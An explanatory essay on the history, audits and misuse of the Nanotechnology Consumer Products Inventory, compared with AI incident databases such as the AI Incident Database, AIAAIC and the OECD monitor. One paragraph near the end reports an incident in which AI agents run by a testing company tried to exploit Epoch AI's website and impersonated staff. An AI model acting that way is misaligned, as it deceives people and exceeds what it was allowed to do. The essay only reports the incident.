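# The Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory as a Model for AI Registries

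## How the nanotechnology inventory was built, audited and rebuilt

The Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory is a free online list of products, from socks to hard drives, that are said to contain nanomaterials, which are materials that people make or structure at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington think tank that Congress chartered in 1968, began the list in 2005 and rebuilt it with Virginia Tech, a public university, in 2013. Between those dates, a group of outside academics audited part of the list and were not impressed. Anyone who sets up a public list of AI systems, or of the harms they cause, has to make the same decisions as the people who ran the inventory: what to count, who supplies the information, who checks it,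 what to do with old entries, and what the published total means.

Manufacturers use nanomaterials for the special properties that people attribute to materials at that scale. For example, carbon nanotubes toughen hockey sticks, and silver nanoparticles kill bacteria in socks. When the inventory went live, a reporter for Science News (2006) remarked that the products on it didn't look out of the ordinary. US law did little to help shoppers identify them, because it has no provisions specific to nanomaterials, which fall under the general statutes on chemicals, pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics. Shoppers usually learned that a product contained nanomaterials only if the maker chose to advertise it.

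Federal agencies didn't know much more. According to the launch announcement, Pew Charitable Trusts' *First-Ever Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory Accessible To Public* (2006), the government relied on market data from EmTech Research and accepted an estimate of about 80 consumer products. Nobody had a broad list of specific products that the public could easily consult.

The Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large US charity, had founded the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in 2005 to help people anticipate the technology's possible health and environmental effects. Andrew Maynard, the project's science adviser, started the inventory. Todd Kuiken, a researcher at the center, recalled in Physics Today's *Taking stock of the nanotechnology consumer products market* (2014) that "most people talked about such products in the future tense" at the time, and that the project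 wanted to show what already existed. The first version was a PDF listing 54 products. On 10 March 2006 the project put a searchable version online with 212 products, well over twice the official estimate.

The list then grew quickly, passing 1,000 products in August 2009. The project timed the announcement, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech-Enabled Consumer Products Top the 1,000 Mark* (2009), to coincide with the first public hearing on nanotechnology at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had fewer than 400 staff to oversee 15,000 types of product. The count already had some political use. The project expected the list to reach nearly 1,600 within two years at the current rate, but it took four.

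### From a web search to an entry

In the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Background*, a page on the inventory's website, staff describe how they worked. They searched the web, sometimes broadly and sometimes one category of goods at a time, and followed up leads from news articles and mailing lists. They used nothing that wasn't online, on the reasoning that anyone with an internet connection could then check an entry. At first they relied mainly on English-language pages from manufacturers (in May 2007 they added 16 products from Chinese sites with the help of Google's translation tool). They then held each product against three criteria:

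- Consumers can readily buy it.
- The manufacturer, or another source, identifies it as nano-based.
- The claim appears reasonable.

The third was a judgement by staff, and the page gives no rule for it. Staff tested no products and did not initially try to verify manufacturers' public claims. They disclosed this and conceded that some products without any nanotechnology had "undoubtedly slipped through".

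The inventory therefore counts nano-claims, which are statements by a manufacturer or someone else that a product contains nanomaterials or uses nanotechnology. It leaves out a sock full of silver nanoparticles if nobody mentions them, but it can include a sock without any if the label claims them. An unchanged product can also leave the active list if its maker drops the word "nano" from the website.

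The inventory also counts products inconsistently. Staff listed only a few examples from companies with many similar products, sometimes entered a whole product line as one item, and added "generic" entries for things like processor chips. IEEE Spectrum's *Reconsidering The One Thousand Nanotech Consumer Product Inventory* questions why every PC and assorted Macs needed their own entries when the nanoscale parts were the chips and hard disks inside.

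Because the inventory counts advertised claims, it favours nanomaterials that help sell products. By March 2015 silver appeared in 438 of 1,814 entries, or 24%, more than any other nanomaterial, although the world produces about fifty times as much nanoscale titanium dioxide by mass. This is probably mostly because "antibacterial silver" is a selling point. The transistors in an ordinary phone also have nanoscale components, but phone makers rarely advertise this, and the team that rebuilt the inventory thought such devices "grossly underrepresented". *Nanotechnology* (2007) reported that more than 60% of the 580 products listed in October 2007 were "un-geeky" things like tennis rackets, clothing and health products. That share partly reflects what was in the shops, but surely also which companies chose to advertise their products as "nano".

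The list is still decent evidence that a given company made a given claim, but it is much weaker evidence about exposure, tonnage or market size.

### The 2010 audit

The main outside check came from a communication research group at North Carolina State University. In *Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies – Consumer Product Inventory Evaluated* (2010), Berube, Searson and colleagues examined how reliable the entries were, because so many reports and articles were citing the inventory's total.

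Over two and a half weeks in January 2010, they searched the inventory for four words and coded all 391 products returned: 82 for "carbon", 27 for "gold", 258 for "silver" and 24 for "iron". They visited the websites linked to each product and recorded, among other things, whether the links worked, whether a buyer could get the product, and whether the site claimed the product used nanotechnology. A second round of coding on a tenth of the sample gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Kappa measures how far ratings agree beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), so the coding was fairly consistent.

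They confirmed that 193 products (49%) were available and 80 (20%) were not. For the other 118 (30%) they couldn't tell, often because the links were dead or the site gave no way to buy. They also found that 39% of the products came from companies that sold only to other businesses, which is hard to reconcile with a criterion about what consumers can readily buy. Some makers of purported carbon-nanoparticle products denied using nanoparticles, including a tennis racket company that insisted by email that its rackets had none.

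Berube and colleagues called their sample random, but they took every hit for four search words. Two thirds of the hits were silver. The 49% describes those 391 products and can't simply be applied to the thousand or so on the whole list. Five months before the audit, the project had also begun marking products that had vanished from the web. The auditors don't mention these marks, so the project may have already flagged some of the 80 products they found unavailable.

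Of 23 iron products (24 in the methods section), 20 seemed to use no iron nanotechnology. The search box matched words in a product's name or description, so a search for "iron" returned blow dryers, flat irons and curling irons. The inventory today includes an "Andis Elevate 1-1/2 Nano Silver Gold Curling Iron", with silver in the nanomaterial field, which would appear under three of the four search words. The auditors acknowledged that the result called the sensitivity of the search into question, but they also counted it against the reliability of the list. The result mostly shows that the inventory lacked a proper field for the nanomaterial. The same flaw may have affected the gold result, in which 9 of 27 products used no nanotechnology.

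Anyone could suggest a product through findNano, an iPhone app that let users send in a product name, a company name and a photo, but project staff decided whether to list it. The critics' bluntest charge was that almost anyone could post a product, yet the app text they quote asks users to submit an entry "and we'll review it for addition to our inventory". They were right that nobody verified the products were legitimate, which the project had already admitted.

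The change log, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Updates*, has dated entries going back to March 2006, so the related charge that nothing indicated when the list changed looks overstated. Staff recorded removals as well as additions. For example, they dropped a chocolate chewing gum after the company's chief executive told the New York Times that its nanoscale confections weren't ready for market and weren't gum. Staff also explained that the "NEW" symbol marked products "recently added", but they didn't say how recently, so the auditors' question about that was fair.

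The finding about availability holds up best. The inventory was supposed to list products people could buy, but a large share of its entries were products that a careful person could not confirm were for sale.

### The 2013 rebuild

The rebuild grew out of a conversation between Maynard, by then at the University of Michigan, and a friend at Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech's Center for Sustainable Nanotechnology became the Wilson Center's partner. The overhaul cost $25,000, according to Physics Today. Work began in 2012, and the new version went live in October 2013.

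The team added eight descriptors, guided by a survey of 68 experts. Six describe the nanomaterial: its composition, shape and size, coating, location in the product, function there, and how a user might come into contact with it. The seventh, "Researchers say", is a text field for extracts from published papers. The eighth, "How much we know", is a confidence rating of the support for the nano-claim. The table defines the rating's categories and gives the number of entries in each in 2026, from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Category 1*, *Category 2*, *Category 3*, *Category 4* and *Category 5* lists.

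| Category | What stands behind the nano-claim | Entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extensively verified | Maker's technical information, plus an independent test of the product or publications that describe it | 12 |
| 2. Verified | Maker's technical information, plus outside documents about the nanomaterial it is said to contain | 37 |
| 3. Manufacturer-supported | Maker's technical information only, such as a datasheet or microscope images | 131 |
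| 4. Unsupported | Maker's claim, with no specifics | 945 |
| 5. Not advertised by manufacturer | A claim from someone else, typically a news story or a shop | 209 |

The five categories don't quite form a scale. Products supported only by marketing go into Category 4 by default, and an entry can move up from there as documents are found. Category 5 is separate from this progression. The team's 2015 paper described it as a class for products "shown to contain nanomaterials" that the manufacturer doesn't mention, but on the website a shop's description is enough, which is a very different standard of evidence.

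The top category also needs careful reading, because the rating is based on a product's documentation rather than its performance. One well-documented entry is a tungsten disulfide additive for engine oil, with research papers supporting both the ingredient and its effect. Another of the twelve is LifeWave's "Energy Enhancer", for which the list names no nanomaterial. According to LifeWave's marketing in Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Silent Nights patches* (2007), the company's sleep patches "gently stimulate acupuncture points".

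In the first results, 71% of products lacked enough information to support the nano-claim, and nine made the top category. The team's account gives two bases for the 71%. The summary gives 1,288 of all 1,814 products, while the body gives 71% of the 1,259 products the team rated, or about 894. The summary figure can't be right, because it exceeds the number of products rated. Somebody seems to have multiplied 71% by the full total. The 71% is therefore best read as a share of rated entries. The 2026 counts fit that reading, since the 945 unsupported entries are 71% of the 1,334 with a rating but only 52% of the whole list.

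To fill the gaps, the team turned to crowdsourcing. Contributors had to request an account and give a reason, staff reviewed the request, and a curator had to approve each suggested edit before it appeared. In 2014 Marina Quadros, the Virginia Tech center's associate director, said the inventory needed contributors more than anything else. By early 2015 the site had received 557 account requests, but only about 10 people from outside the team had suggested an edit. All the suggestions came from industry and academia, and none from the ordinary consumers the team had also hoped to attract. So few people contributed probably because looking up particle sizes for someone else's database is dull work and the account offered little in return.

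The team concluded that the changes met most of the published criticisms, which is fair as far as the design goes. Critics had asked for scientific data, more ways to search, more frequent updates and a mark on products that were no longer for sale, and the new version had a place for each of these. A university group now helped with the upkeep, as Berube and colleagues had recommended. But the information was often missing, and about half the entries (49%) still didn't give the composition of the nanomaterial. The new version also lacked some things the auditors had recommended, namely ongoing funding, a protocol to separate products that contain nanomaterials from those merely made with nanotechnology, and a provisional listing while someone wrote to the company to verify the claim. The provisional listing seems like the easiest real check to carry out, because it would have relied on a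 few staff emails instead of hundreds of volunteers.

### What the total counts

An archived entry is one that the curators keep on file although they can no longer confirm that the product is on sale or that anyone still makes the nano-claim. Whether the headline total includes such entries matters a good deal, and the 2015 account doesn't spell it out. Its table of yearly figures allows a check:

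| Year | Total | Added | Archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 803 | 223 | 0 |
| 2009 | 1,015 | 212 | 107 |
| 2010 | 1,015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 1,015 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 1,438 | 426 | 0 |
| 2013 | 1,628 | 190 | 288 |
| 2014 | 1,814 | 238 | 223 |

The total of 1,814 seems to include withdrawn products, so the number still on sale with a current nanotechnology claim would be about 1,196. The archived column sums to 618, which is 34% of 1,814, and the team wrote that 34% of the entries had been archived. The yearly totals also suggest that withdrawn products were counted. The 2009 total of 1,015 is 803 plus 212, without subtracting the 107 products that left, and the 2013 total follows the same method.

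This is an inference, and the figures are inconsistent. The 2014 row doesn't add up on either reading. The team also said the share of health and fitness products (762, or 42%) excluded archived ones, yet 762 is 42% of the full 1,814. For 2011, the text gives 1,314 products and the table gives 1,015. The text is almost certainly more accurate, because the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies logged 303 additions and a total of 1,317 on 10 March 2011. The relaunch announcement, Wilson Center's *Inventory Finds Increase in Consumer Products Containing Nanoscale Materials*, also described 1,628 as a 24% rise on the previous update, which implies about 1,313. Whoever compiled the table may have counted the 2011 additions in the 2012 row.

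The live site makes it much safer to infer that the inventory's current total includes archived products. In 2026 the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *All Products* list has 1,833 entries and its *Archive* has 761. Of the 25 products on one page of the full list, starting with a "Nano-Silver Cutting Board", 12 also appear in the archive. If every archived product is also in the full list, only about 1,072 entries are active, and the total overstates the number of active entries by about 70%.

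### Who looks after it now

Probably nobody maintains the inventory now. The site's summary of the data, Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Analysis* (2013), still gives the October 2013 figures, and the change log stops in March 2011, before the rebuild. The total has risen by only 19 since March 2015. Someone kept working for a while after that date, since the archive has grown by about 140 entries and the number of rated products by 75, but the site doesn't show when this stopped. Small errors remain in Category 5, which includes four models of holographic microscope filed under appliances, a laboratory technique for measuring heat flow filed under home furnishings, and the same pair of chinos listed twice.

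The Wilson Center now has few staff. In March 2025, President Trump ordered it eliminated to the maximum extent the law allowed (Bravender 2025, *Trump orders cuts to DC think tank*). By early April the center had put nearly all its employees, about 130 people, on leave (Reuters 2025, *Trump administration shutters DC foreign policy think tank Wilson Center*). Its president, Natasha Jacome, later said the order had reduced the center to its "statutory minimum" (Bravender 2025, *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*). In November 2026 the center's *Staff Team* page listed ten people in management, finance, fundraising and fellowships, and none in science or technology.

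The unsupported-claims list had not changed for years before the cuts. A copy from January 2025, before the order, has the same 945 entries as the list in 2026. The cuts therefore aren't to blame for the state of the inventory, but they probably removed the people most likely to resume work on it. The website is still online, and its introductory page, Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *About the Nanotechnology Consumer Products Inventory*, still gives a "living" inventory as the goal. The page lists no maintainer and gives a Wilson Center mailbox for new and updated information, but it's unclear whether anyone still checks that mailbox.

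## How researchers, campaigners and governments used the inventory

Many people relied on the inventory while staff were still updating it. To plan the 2013 rebuild, the Virginia Tech team sent a survey to 147 people who had published on nanotechnology in consumer products, gone to recent conferences in the field or worked in the industry. Of the 68 who replied, 88% had used the inventory in their work, and all of them thought they would or might use it again. About half (51%) had taken data from it for research, and 74% expected to do so. Respondents also used it to teach, to argue for regulation, and to justify research in papers and grant proposals.

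The team chose people who worked on consumer products, and anyone who had never opened the inventory had less reason to answer. The 88% is therefore not an estimate for nanotechnology researchers in general.

The inventory was probably most useful for finding products to test. For a 2013 study of children's exposure to silver, Marina Quadros and colleagues picked some of their test products from it, according to Physics Today. Researchers at the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took part. The team tested a plush toy, fabrics, sippy cups, breast-milk storage bags, cleaning products and humidifiers, and measured how much silver came out into liquids such as orange juice, milk formula and synthetic saliva. Sweat and urine drew out the most, up to 38% of the silver in a product, while tap water drew out 1.5% at most. The inventory's weaknesses did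 little harm here because the researchers measured the silver themselves, so a false nano-claim would have wasted only the price of the product.

### How the total became a statistic

Other people needed only the inventory's total. In 2010, Berube and colleagues found more than 700 academic publications that cited the inventory. They complained that researchers used the total "as if it is valid", although some called it a sample.

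Bloomberg Law's *Labeling and Warning for Products Containing Engineered Nanomaterials* gives "over 1,300 products on the market" as of March 2011, up nearly 521% in five years. According to a note, the inventory surveys advertised products, so it may include too many or too few. The total also seems to include the 107 products that staff had archived in 2009, so "on the market" was wrong for some of them, according to the project's own records.

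A web page of NIST, the US standards agency, instead gives a rate of three or four new nanotechnology products entering the market each week. Staff added entries to the inventory at a similar pace in 2008 and 2009, about four a week. *Tiny Ingredients, Big Risks* (Illuminato 2014), a report for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, credited the same rate to the Wilson Center but applied it to foods alone. That would mean at least 150 new foods a year, whereas Illuminato's own list had grown by 79 in six years.

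The Wilson Center also projected the inventory's growth. In *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, Rejeski reported that a straight line fitted to the totals predicted 1,700 products by 2013. The line had an R-squared of 0.996, meaning it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the totals. When the inventory was relaunched in October 2013, it listed 1,628 products, only 4% fewer than projected.

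An earlier fit in the same chapter was less accurate than this forecast appears to be. It had an R-squared of 0.9949 and projected 1,500 products by 2011, but the inventory reached 1,317 that March and seems to have stayed there for the rest of the year.

A high R-squared is easy to get with running totals. Suppose staff add 100, 300, 150, 250 and 200 products in five successive years. The additions vary threefold, yet a straight line through the totals (100, 400, 550, 800 and 1,000) has an R-squared of 0.99. Each total includes all the earlier additions, which smooths out the differences between years, and the totals can't fall if archived products stay in the count.

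The count also depends on how hard staff look. If a small team has time to write up about 220 products a year, and many more are waiting to be found, the total will rise by about 220 a year whether the market is growing or shrinking. The inventory's total rose by 224 in 2007, 223 in 2008 and 212 in 2009, which is suspiciously steady for a new market and about what one would expect from a team with fixed hours. It then stalled, and started to grow again when the rebuild brought in more people to search. The 2013 total came close to the projection only because it included withdrawn products. Without the 395 that the team had archived by the end of that year, the inventory had about 1,230, more than a quarter below the projection.

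The inventory's total also depended on what counted as one entry. Dexter Johnson of IEEE Spectrum objected to separate entries for every PC and suggested limiting the electronics section to hard disk drives and chips with small features. That rule would have cut the total even if the products on sale stayed the same. Johnson also relayed a blogger's suggestion that the list kept growing because the project wanted government money. Neither seems to have had evidence for this, but the project did use the growth to argue that regulators faced "significant oversight challenges".

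Stacey Frederick, a Duke University researcher who studied the commercialization of nanotechnology, defended the inventory in Physics Today. She said people cited its product count as the official size of the market because they had few other sources, and that it was unfair to blame the inventory for this given the disclaimers on its website. She is about half right, since the disclaimers were clear but the project also publicized the total, published projections from it and timed an announcement to a regulator's hearing. The front page, Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Consumer Products Inventory*, promotes the list in the same sentence as the caveat, and describes it as "not comprehensive" but the best available look at "1,600+ manufacturer-identified" products. "Manufacturer-identified" is also inaccurate, because the inventory has a category for products whose manufacturers make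 no nanotechnology claim.

### The titanium dioxide dispute

That category caused the inventory's most public trouble. In May 2014 Friends of the Earth announced that unlabelled "nanofood" on the American market had increased tenfold since 2008. Its press release, *New report* (2014), named Hershey's chocolate, Kraft American Singles and Trix cereal, and described the listed products as "known to contain nanomaterials". The group had taken its list from the inventory as of 19 February 2014. Mother Jones and other outlets then ran stories about nanoscale titanium dioxide in food.

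Titanium dioxide, which food makers use as a whitener, is the nanomaterial named in 81 of the 85 entries in the current version of the list. Most are familiar groceries, including Oreos, Twinkies and M&Ms, that were on sale long before 2008. The tenfold increase therefore probably came much more from adding existing products to the inventory than from food makers using new ingredients.

The evidence for individual products was also thin. Friends of the Earth tested none of them and acknowledged in a note that it couldn't guarantee what they contained. Only four entries have an asterisk for laboratory testing, which another group, As You Sow, had commissioned in 2013. Nobody seems to have checked the list closely. It includes an espresso machine, the Saeco Primea Ring, among "food and beverage products", and puts Purest Colloids' MesoGold under titanium dioxide, although the name suggests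 gold. Illuminato also used "nano" for particles up to 1,000 nanometres, ten times the usual limit, arguing that particles of that size may pose similar risks.

Companies objected, and by 13 June Friends of the Earth had removed 11 products from its list and added two others. It made the removals because the companies said they didn't put nanoscale titanium dioxide in those products. So the group had listed the foods on someone else's word and took them off on the manufacturers' word, in both cases without a test. (The correction was also incomplete: the text of the report still gives 87 products.)

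The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies replied five days later in *A Statement about the PEN Consumer Products Inventory and Titanium Dioxide* (2014). Staff wrote that the campaigners and journalists could have avoided much of the confusion by getting in touch, because all the products in these stories were in Category 5. They quoted Andrew Maynard, who had started the inventory and wrote that it "was never meant to be comprehensive or authoritative". "All" may be a slight overstatement if it covers the whole Friends of the Earth list, which includes a drink called Nanotea and a "Nanoceuticals" diet shake, whose makers openly referred to nanotechnology in the product names.

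The project described Category 5 inconsistently, which makes the reply less convincing. The category is "the lowest confidence level" in the reply but "shown to contain nanomaterials" in the 2015 paper. The website's definition requires only a claim from a source other than the manufacturer, such as a news story, a shop or (in one version) a research paper.

Friends of the Earth was justified in writing "known to contain" under the 2015 description of the category, but plainly not under the 2014 description. The website's wording covers both cases, because a laboratory paper and a shop's product blurb are both sources other than the manufacturer. The project presented the category as a measure of how well supported a claim was, although it records only who made the claim.

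I would still put most of the blame on Friends of the Earth.

Readers could tell from the website's wording that a listing might be based on a news story, and they could have resolved any remaining questions by emailing the project.

### Documented use and effects on policy

The inventory clearly got attention, but the evidence that it changed policy is much weaker. Evan Michelson of New York University examined the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in a 2013 case study, which the project summarized in *New Case Study Explores Influence of PEN Efforts* (2013). Michelson saw the project as part of a shift towards technology assessment by non-governmental groups after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The project's work on products near or already on the market drew the most attention, which he took as a lesson in making "the future relevant in the present". He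 also asked how the public could hold such groups to account.

The project used its own work to press for oversight, including in a 2008 report on the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission later requested $7 million for a centre to study nanomaterials in consumer products, but nothing in the record links that request to the inventory. Governments also used the inventory as a source, as Denmark's environment agency did for a 2007 survey of consumer products.

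The EPA made the best-documented official use of the inventory. In January 2008 the agency started a voluntary programme that asked companies to report what they knew about the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. It contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies and associations had reported on 123 nanomaterials, and four companies had agreed to help develop new test data.

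To judge how much was missing, the agency needed a list of what was on sale, but it knew of no comprehensive one. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), staff combined the inventory, which then had 606 products, with a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale kept by the company Nanowerk, though both lists were incomplete. Staff could identify or reasonably guess the nanomaterial in 467 of the inventory's products. They acknowledged that the inventory relied on unverified advertising.

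The two lists and the companies' reports together gave 91 existing chemicals that were probably in commercial use at the nanoscale. Companies had reported on 28 of these, or about 31%. Critics cited a lower share. According to Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the reports covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that the agency thought were probably in commercial production.

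The figures differ largely because one counts chemicals and the other counts nanomaterials. EPA staff treated each physical form of a chemical as a separate nanomaterial, so titanium dioxide particles of 10 and 20 nanometres counted as two. If a company reported only one form, the chemical counted as reported but its other forms did not. The 90% shortfall also probably depends more on Nanowerk's catalogue than on the inventory. The catalogue had 1,332 relevant materials and didn't separate research samples from commercial goods. The inventory still contributed, since 58% of the 48 chemicals that staff found in it were in neither of the other two sets.

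The agency ended the programme in December 2009 and began work on compulsory reporting. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011) attributes the change to the limited response from companies. The agency later proposed a reporting rule, and the supporting paperwork (EPA, 2015) referred readers to the interim report in the rule's public file.

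The inventory helped to measure the failure of a voluntary programme, and that measurement became part of the file for a compulsory one. This is the closest documented link between the inventory and a rule, but it doesn't show that the inventory changed the outcome. Only four companies were willing to help develop test data, so even without the inventory the agency could have seen that the voluntary approach was failing.

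### Risk colours and compulsory registers

In 2012 the Danish Consumer Council, an environmental group and the Technical University of Denmark launched the Nanodatabase, which covers products on the European market that are claimed to contain nanomaterials. It resembles the inventory but adds colour codes for the potential risk to people and the environment. By early 2015 it listed 1,423 products.

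The colours are more useful to a shopper than a confidence rating, but they also require more evidence. The nanomaterial was unknown for 944 of those products, or 66%. The hazard of an unidentified material is hard to assess, although one can still judge whether a product is likely to release particles. A spray, for example, is more likely to do so than a bicycle frame.

The American team declined to rate risks because it wanted manufacturers to take part, Quadros told Physics Today. That was a reasonable decision, but it didn't work, given how few outsiders suggested edits.

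Industry disliked even the lists without colours. Steffi Friedrichs, director general of the Nanotechnology Industries Association in Brussels, told the magazine that databases built on product claims contain "biased information" and tend to turn unjustifiably into "lists of shame". The titanium dioxide dispute a few months later partly supported her criticism, because companies found their brands in the news over entries that nobody had tested. But Friedrichs and the association's members also opposed compulsory reporting, the obvious remedy for a list biased towards companies that advertise. The European consumer groups that catalogued nanosilver products, by contrast, called for compulsory reporting of all nanomaterials in all products.

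Since 2013, France has required companies that make, import or distribute at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare the quantity and its uses to the government. This register corrects the inventory's main bias, because companies must report whether or not "nano" helps their sales. But it records substances and tonnage rather than products, while the inventory lists products without tonnage. Regulators can use the register to learn how much nanoscale silica enters the country, but shoppers can't use it to find out which toothpastes contain any.

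Germany's Federal Environment Agency concluded that a single European register would cost industry less than separate national ones. The European Commission chose an information site instead, the EU Observatory for Nanomaterials, which the European Chemicals Agency launched in 2017. The site compiles existing data and imposes no new reporting requirements on companies, so it does little to uncover uses they haven't already disclosed.

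## AI incident databases compared with the inventory

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. As with the nanotechnology inventory, a small team gathers public claims about a new technology and publishes a running total without testing them. But an incident database lists only these events and doesn't record how many AI systems are in use, whereas the inventory includes products whether or not they hurt anyone. Nobody seems to have compared the two before, although Andrew Maynard, who started the inventory, has written about nanotechnology's lessons for AI.

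The main example is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began building in late 2018. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. One of his models was the database of accidents and near misses kept by aviation authorities, which includes flight data and the findings of expert investigators. He partly credited it with an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. His other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known security flaw a number that everyone can use to refer to it.

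The AI Incident Database took the numbering from cybersecurity, but it has no investigators and nothing like passenger miles.

### From a link to a numbered incident

The database distinguishes between an incident, which is one event, and the reports written about it. Incident 3, for example, covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and had 18 reports in 2020. The Partnership on AI, whose board is split between companies and non-profit groups, first hosted the database. McGregor left the incidents untitled then because the partnership's members would have struggled to agree on titles. A separate organization, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database, and incidents have titles.

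*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules. It defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. "Implicated" means that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as a near harm only if a lucky circumstance outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually doesn't.

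Anyone can submit a report by filling in a form with a link, the text and some basic details. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor adds the new document to it, even if the document is a lawsuit or recall notice from a year later. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident, with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and the names of the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever was harmed.

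Some submissions describe a danger but no event, such as a paper showing that hackers could trick a type of model. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of these had built up in the review queue by 2022. Editors now file them separately as "issues".

Editors check each record against its sources but don't investigate the event. The database therefore counts allegations, much as the inventory counts nano-claims. It has no equivalent of the inventory's confidence rating and relies on cautious wording instead. Of the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026, 142 (96%) have a hedge such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported" in the title, so readers can't learn much from the hedge. A court finding and a single social media post should have different labels. The inventory has faults, but its confidence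 rating was an attempt to make that kind of distinction.

### Size and money

In mid-November 2026 the home page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828. The total number of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. Growth has been fast. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new incident numbers for the three months to January. Editors assigned 109 in the next three months, 148 in the three after that, and another 210 in the following three and a half months or so.

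The database also has far more users than its funding would suggest. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counted more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and over 5,000 reports. That November, people (or their AI agents) transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, and hosting costs jumped in December.

McGregor doubts that philanthropic money suits routine maintenance and wants sponsorship from companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The inventory's history supports his doubt, since its sponsors supported a launch and a rebuild but not the upkeep. Corporate sponsorship risks a conflict of interest, because sponsors would get "direct input into the development of the database" and a company that sells protection against AI failures benefits when the list of failures looks long. There is no sign that any sponsor has influenced the entries,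 but it would be sensible for the database to publish what each one asks for.

### Human curators and automatic news monitoring

AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", is another hand-curated list. Anyone can submit an entry and an editor reviews it, as at the AI Incident Database, but the scope is wider. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), AIAAIC also covers matters like job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, and had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. The wider scope shows in the May 2024 totals, which were 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for the AI Incident Database, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

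The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes articles from a commercial news feed, groups those about the same event, and labels each group an incident or a hazard. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. In September 2026 the OECD site listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

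Much of the gap comes from the kinds of stories the OECD monitor's software includes. One entry from that month is headed "China's Spy Chief Warns of AI-Driven National Security Threats". Another is about AI agents that ask for broad access to users' data. According to the monitor's AI-generated explanation, no harm had occurred and the article contained "only a precautionary warning". Either story would count as an issue at most in the AI Incident Database. The explanation is still useful because readers can see why the entry was included and disagree.

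The choice of database can determine a study's results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 (86%) came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Because the OECD collects its incidents from a news feed, the study's results largely describe news coverage of children and AI.

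Incident 1828 is a useful test of the three designs because the first account came from an organization involved, not from a journalist. In late October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety, tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch AI published a report, and the AI Incident Database based its record on it, giving one number to what the report describes as three events. Epoch AI hadn't verified which models were involved, so it didn't name them or their developers, and a record based on the report can't name them either. A curator at AIAAIC could use the same report. The OECD's monitor would pick up the incident only if a news outlet in its feed covered it, and would then have the journalist's version.

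The table sets the databases beside the inventory.

| Question | The inventory | AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| What do they count? | Products with a nano-claim | Events with an alleged harm or near harm; AIAAIC adds controversies and the OECD adds hazards |
| Who supplies the information? | Mostly manufacturers, through their advertising | Journalists, courts, regulators and organizations involved; for the OECD, news outlets |
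| Who checks it? | Staff, without testing products | Editors at the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, software at the OECD; none of them investigates events |
| What happens to old entries? | Staff archive them, but the total seems to include them | They stay; editors of the AI Incident Database correct, merge or occasionally remove them |
| How do people cite the total? | As the size of the market | As the trend in harm from AI |

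Old entries cause fewer problems in incident databases than in the inventory. A crash in 2018 still belongs in a cumulative total of incidents, whereas a sock that nobody sells any more shouldn't count as a product on the market.

Manufacturers advertised nanomaterials to sell products such as socks, but a company gains nothing by publicizing that its chatbot hurt someone. Incident databases therefore miss harms that nobody outside the company hears about.

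### What the records leave out

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the database's collection, then just over 750 incidents, and describes the cases that the editors found difficult.

Some events have no clear date. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of childcare benefit fraud. Outsiders don't know exactly when the faulty part went into use. The harm went on for years, and many children went into foster care. Editors still have to enter a date. Two incidents in the 2026 batch, a scam with a deepfake of the British consumer champion Martin Lewis and a complaint about dashcams, are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder.

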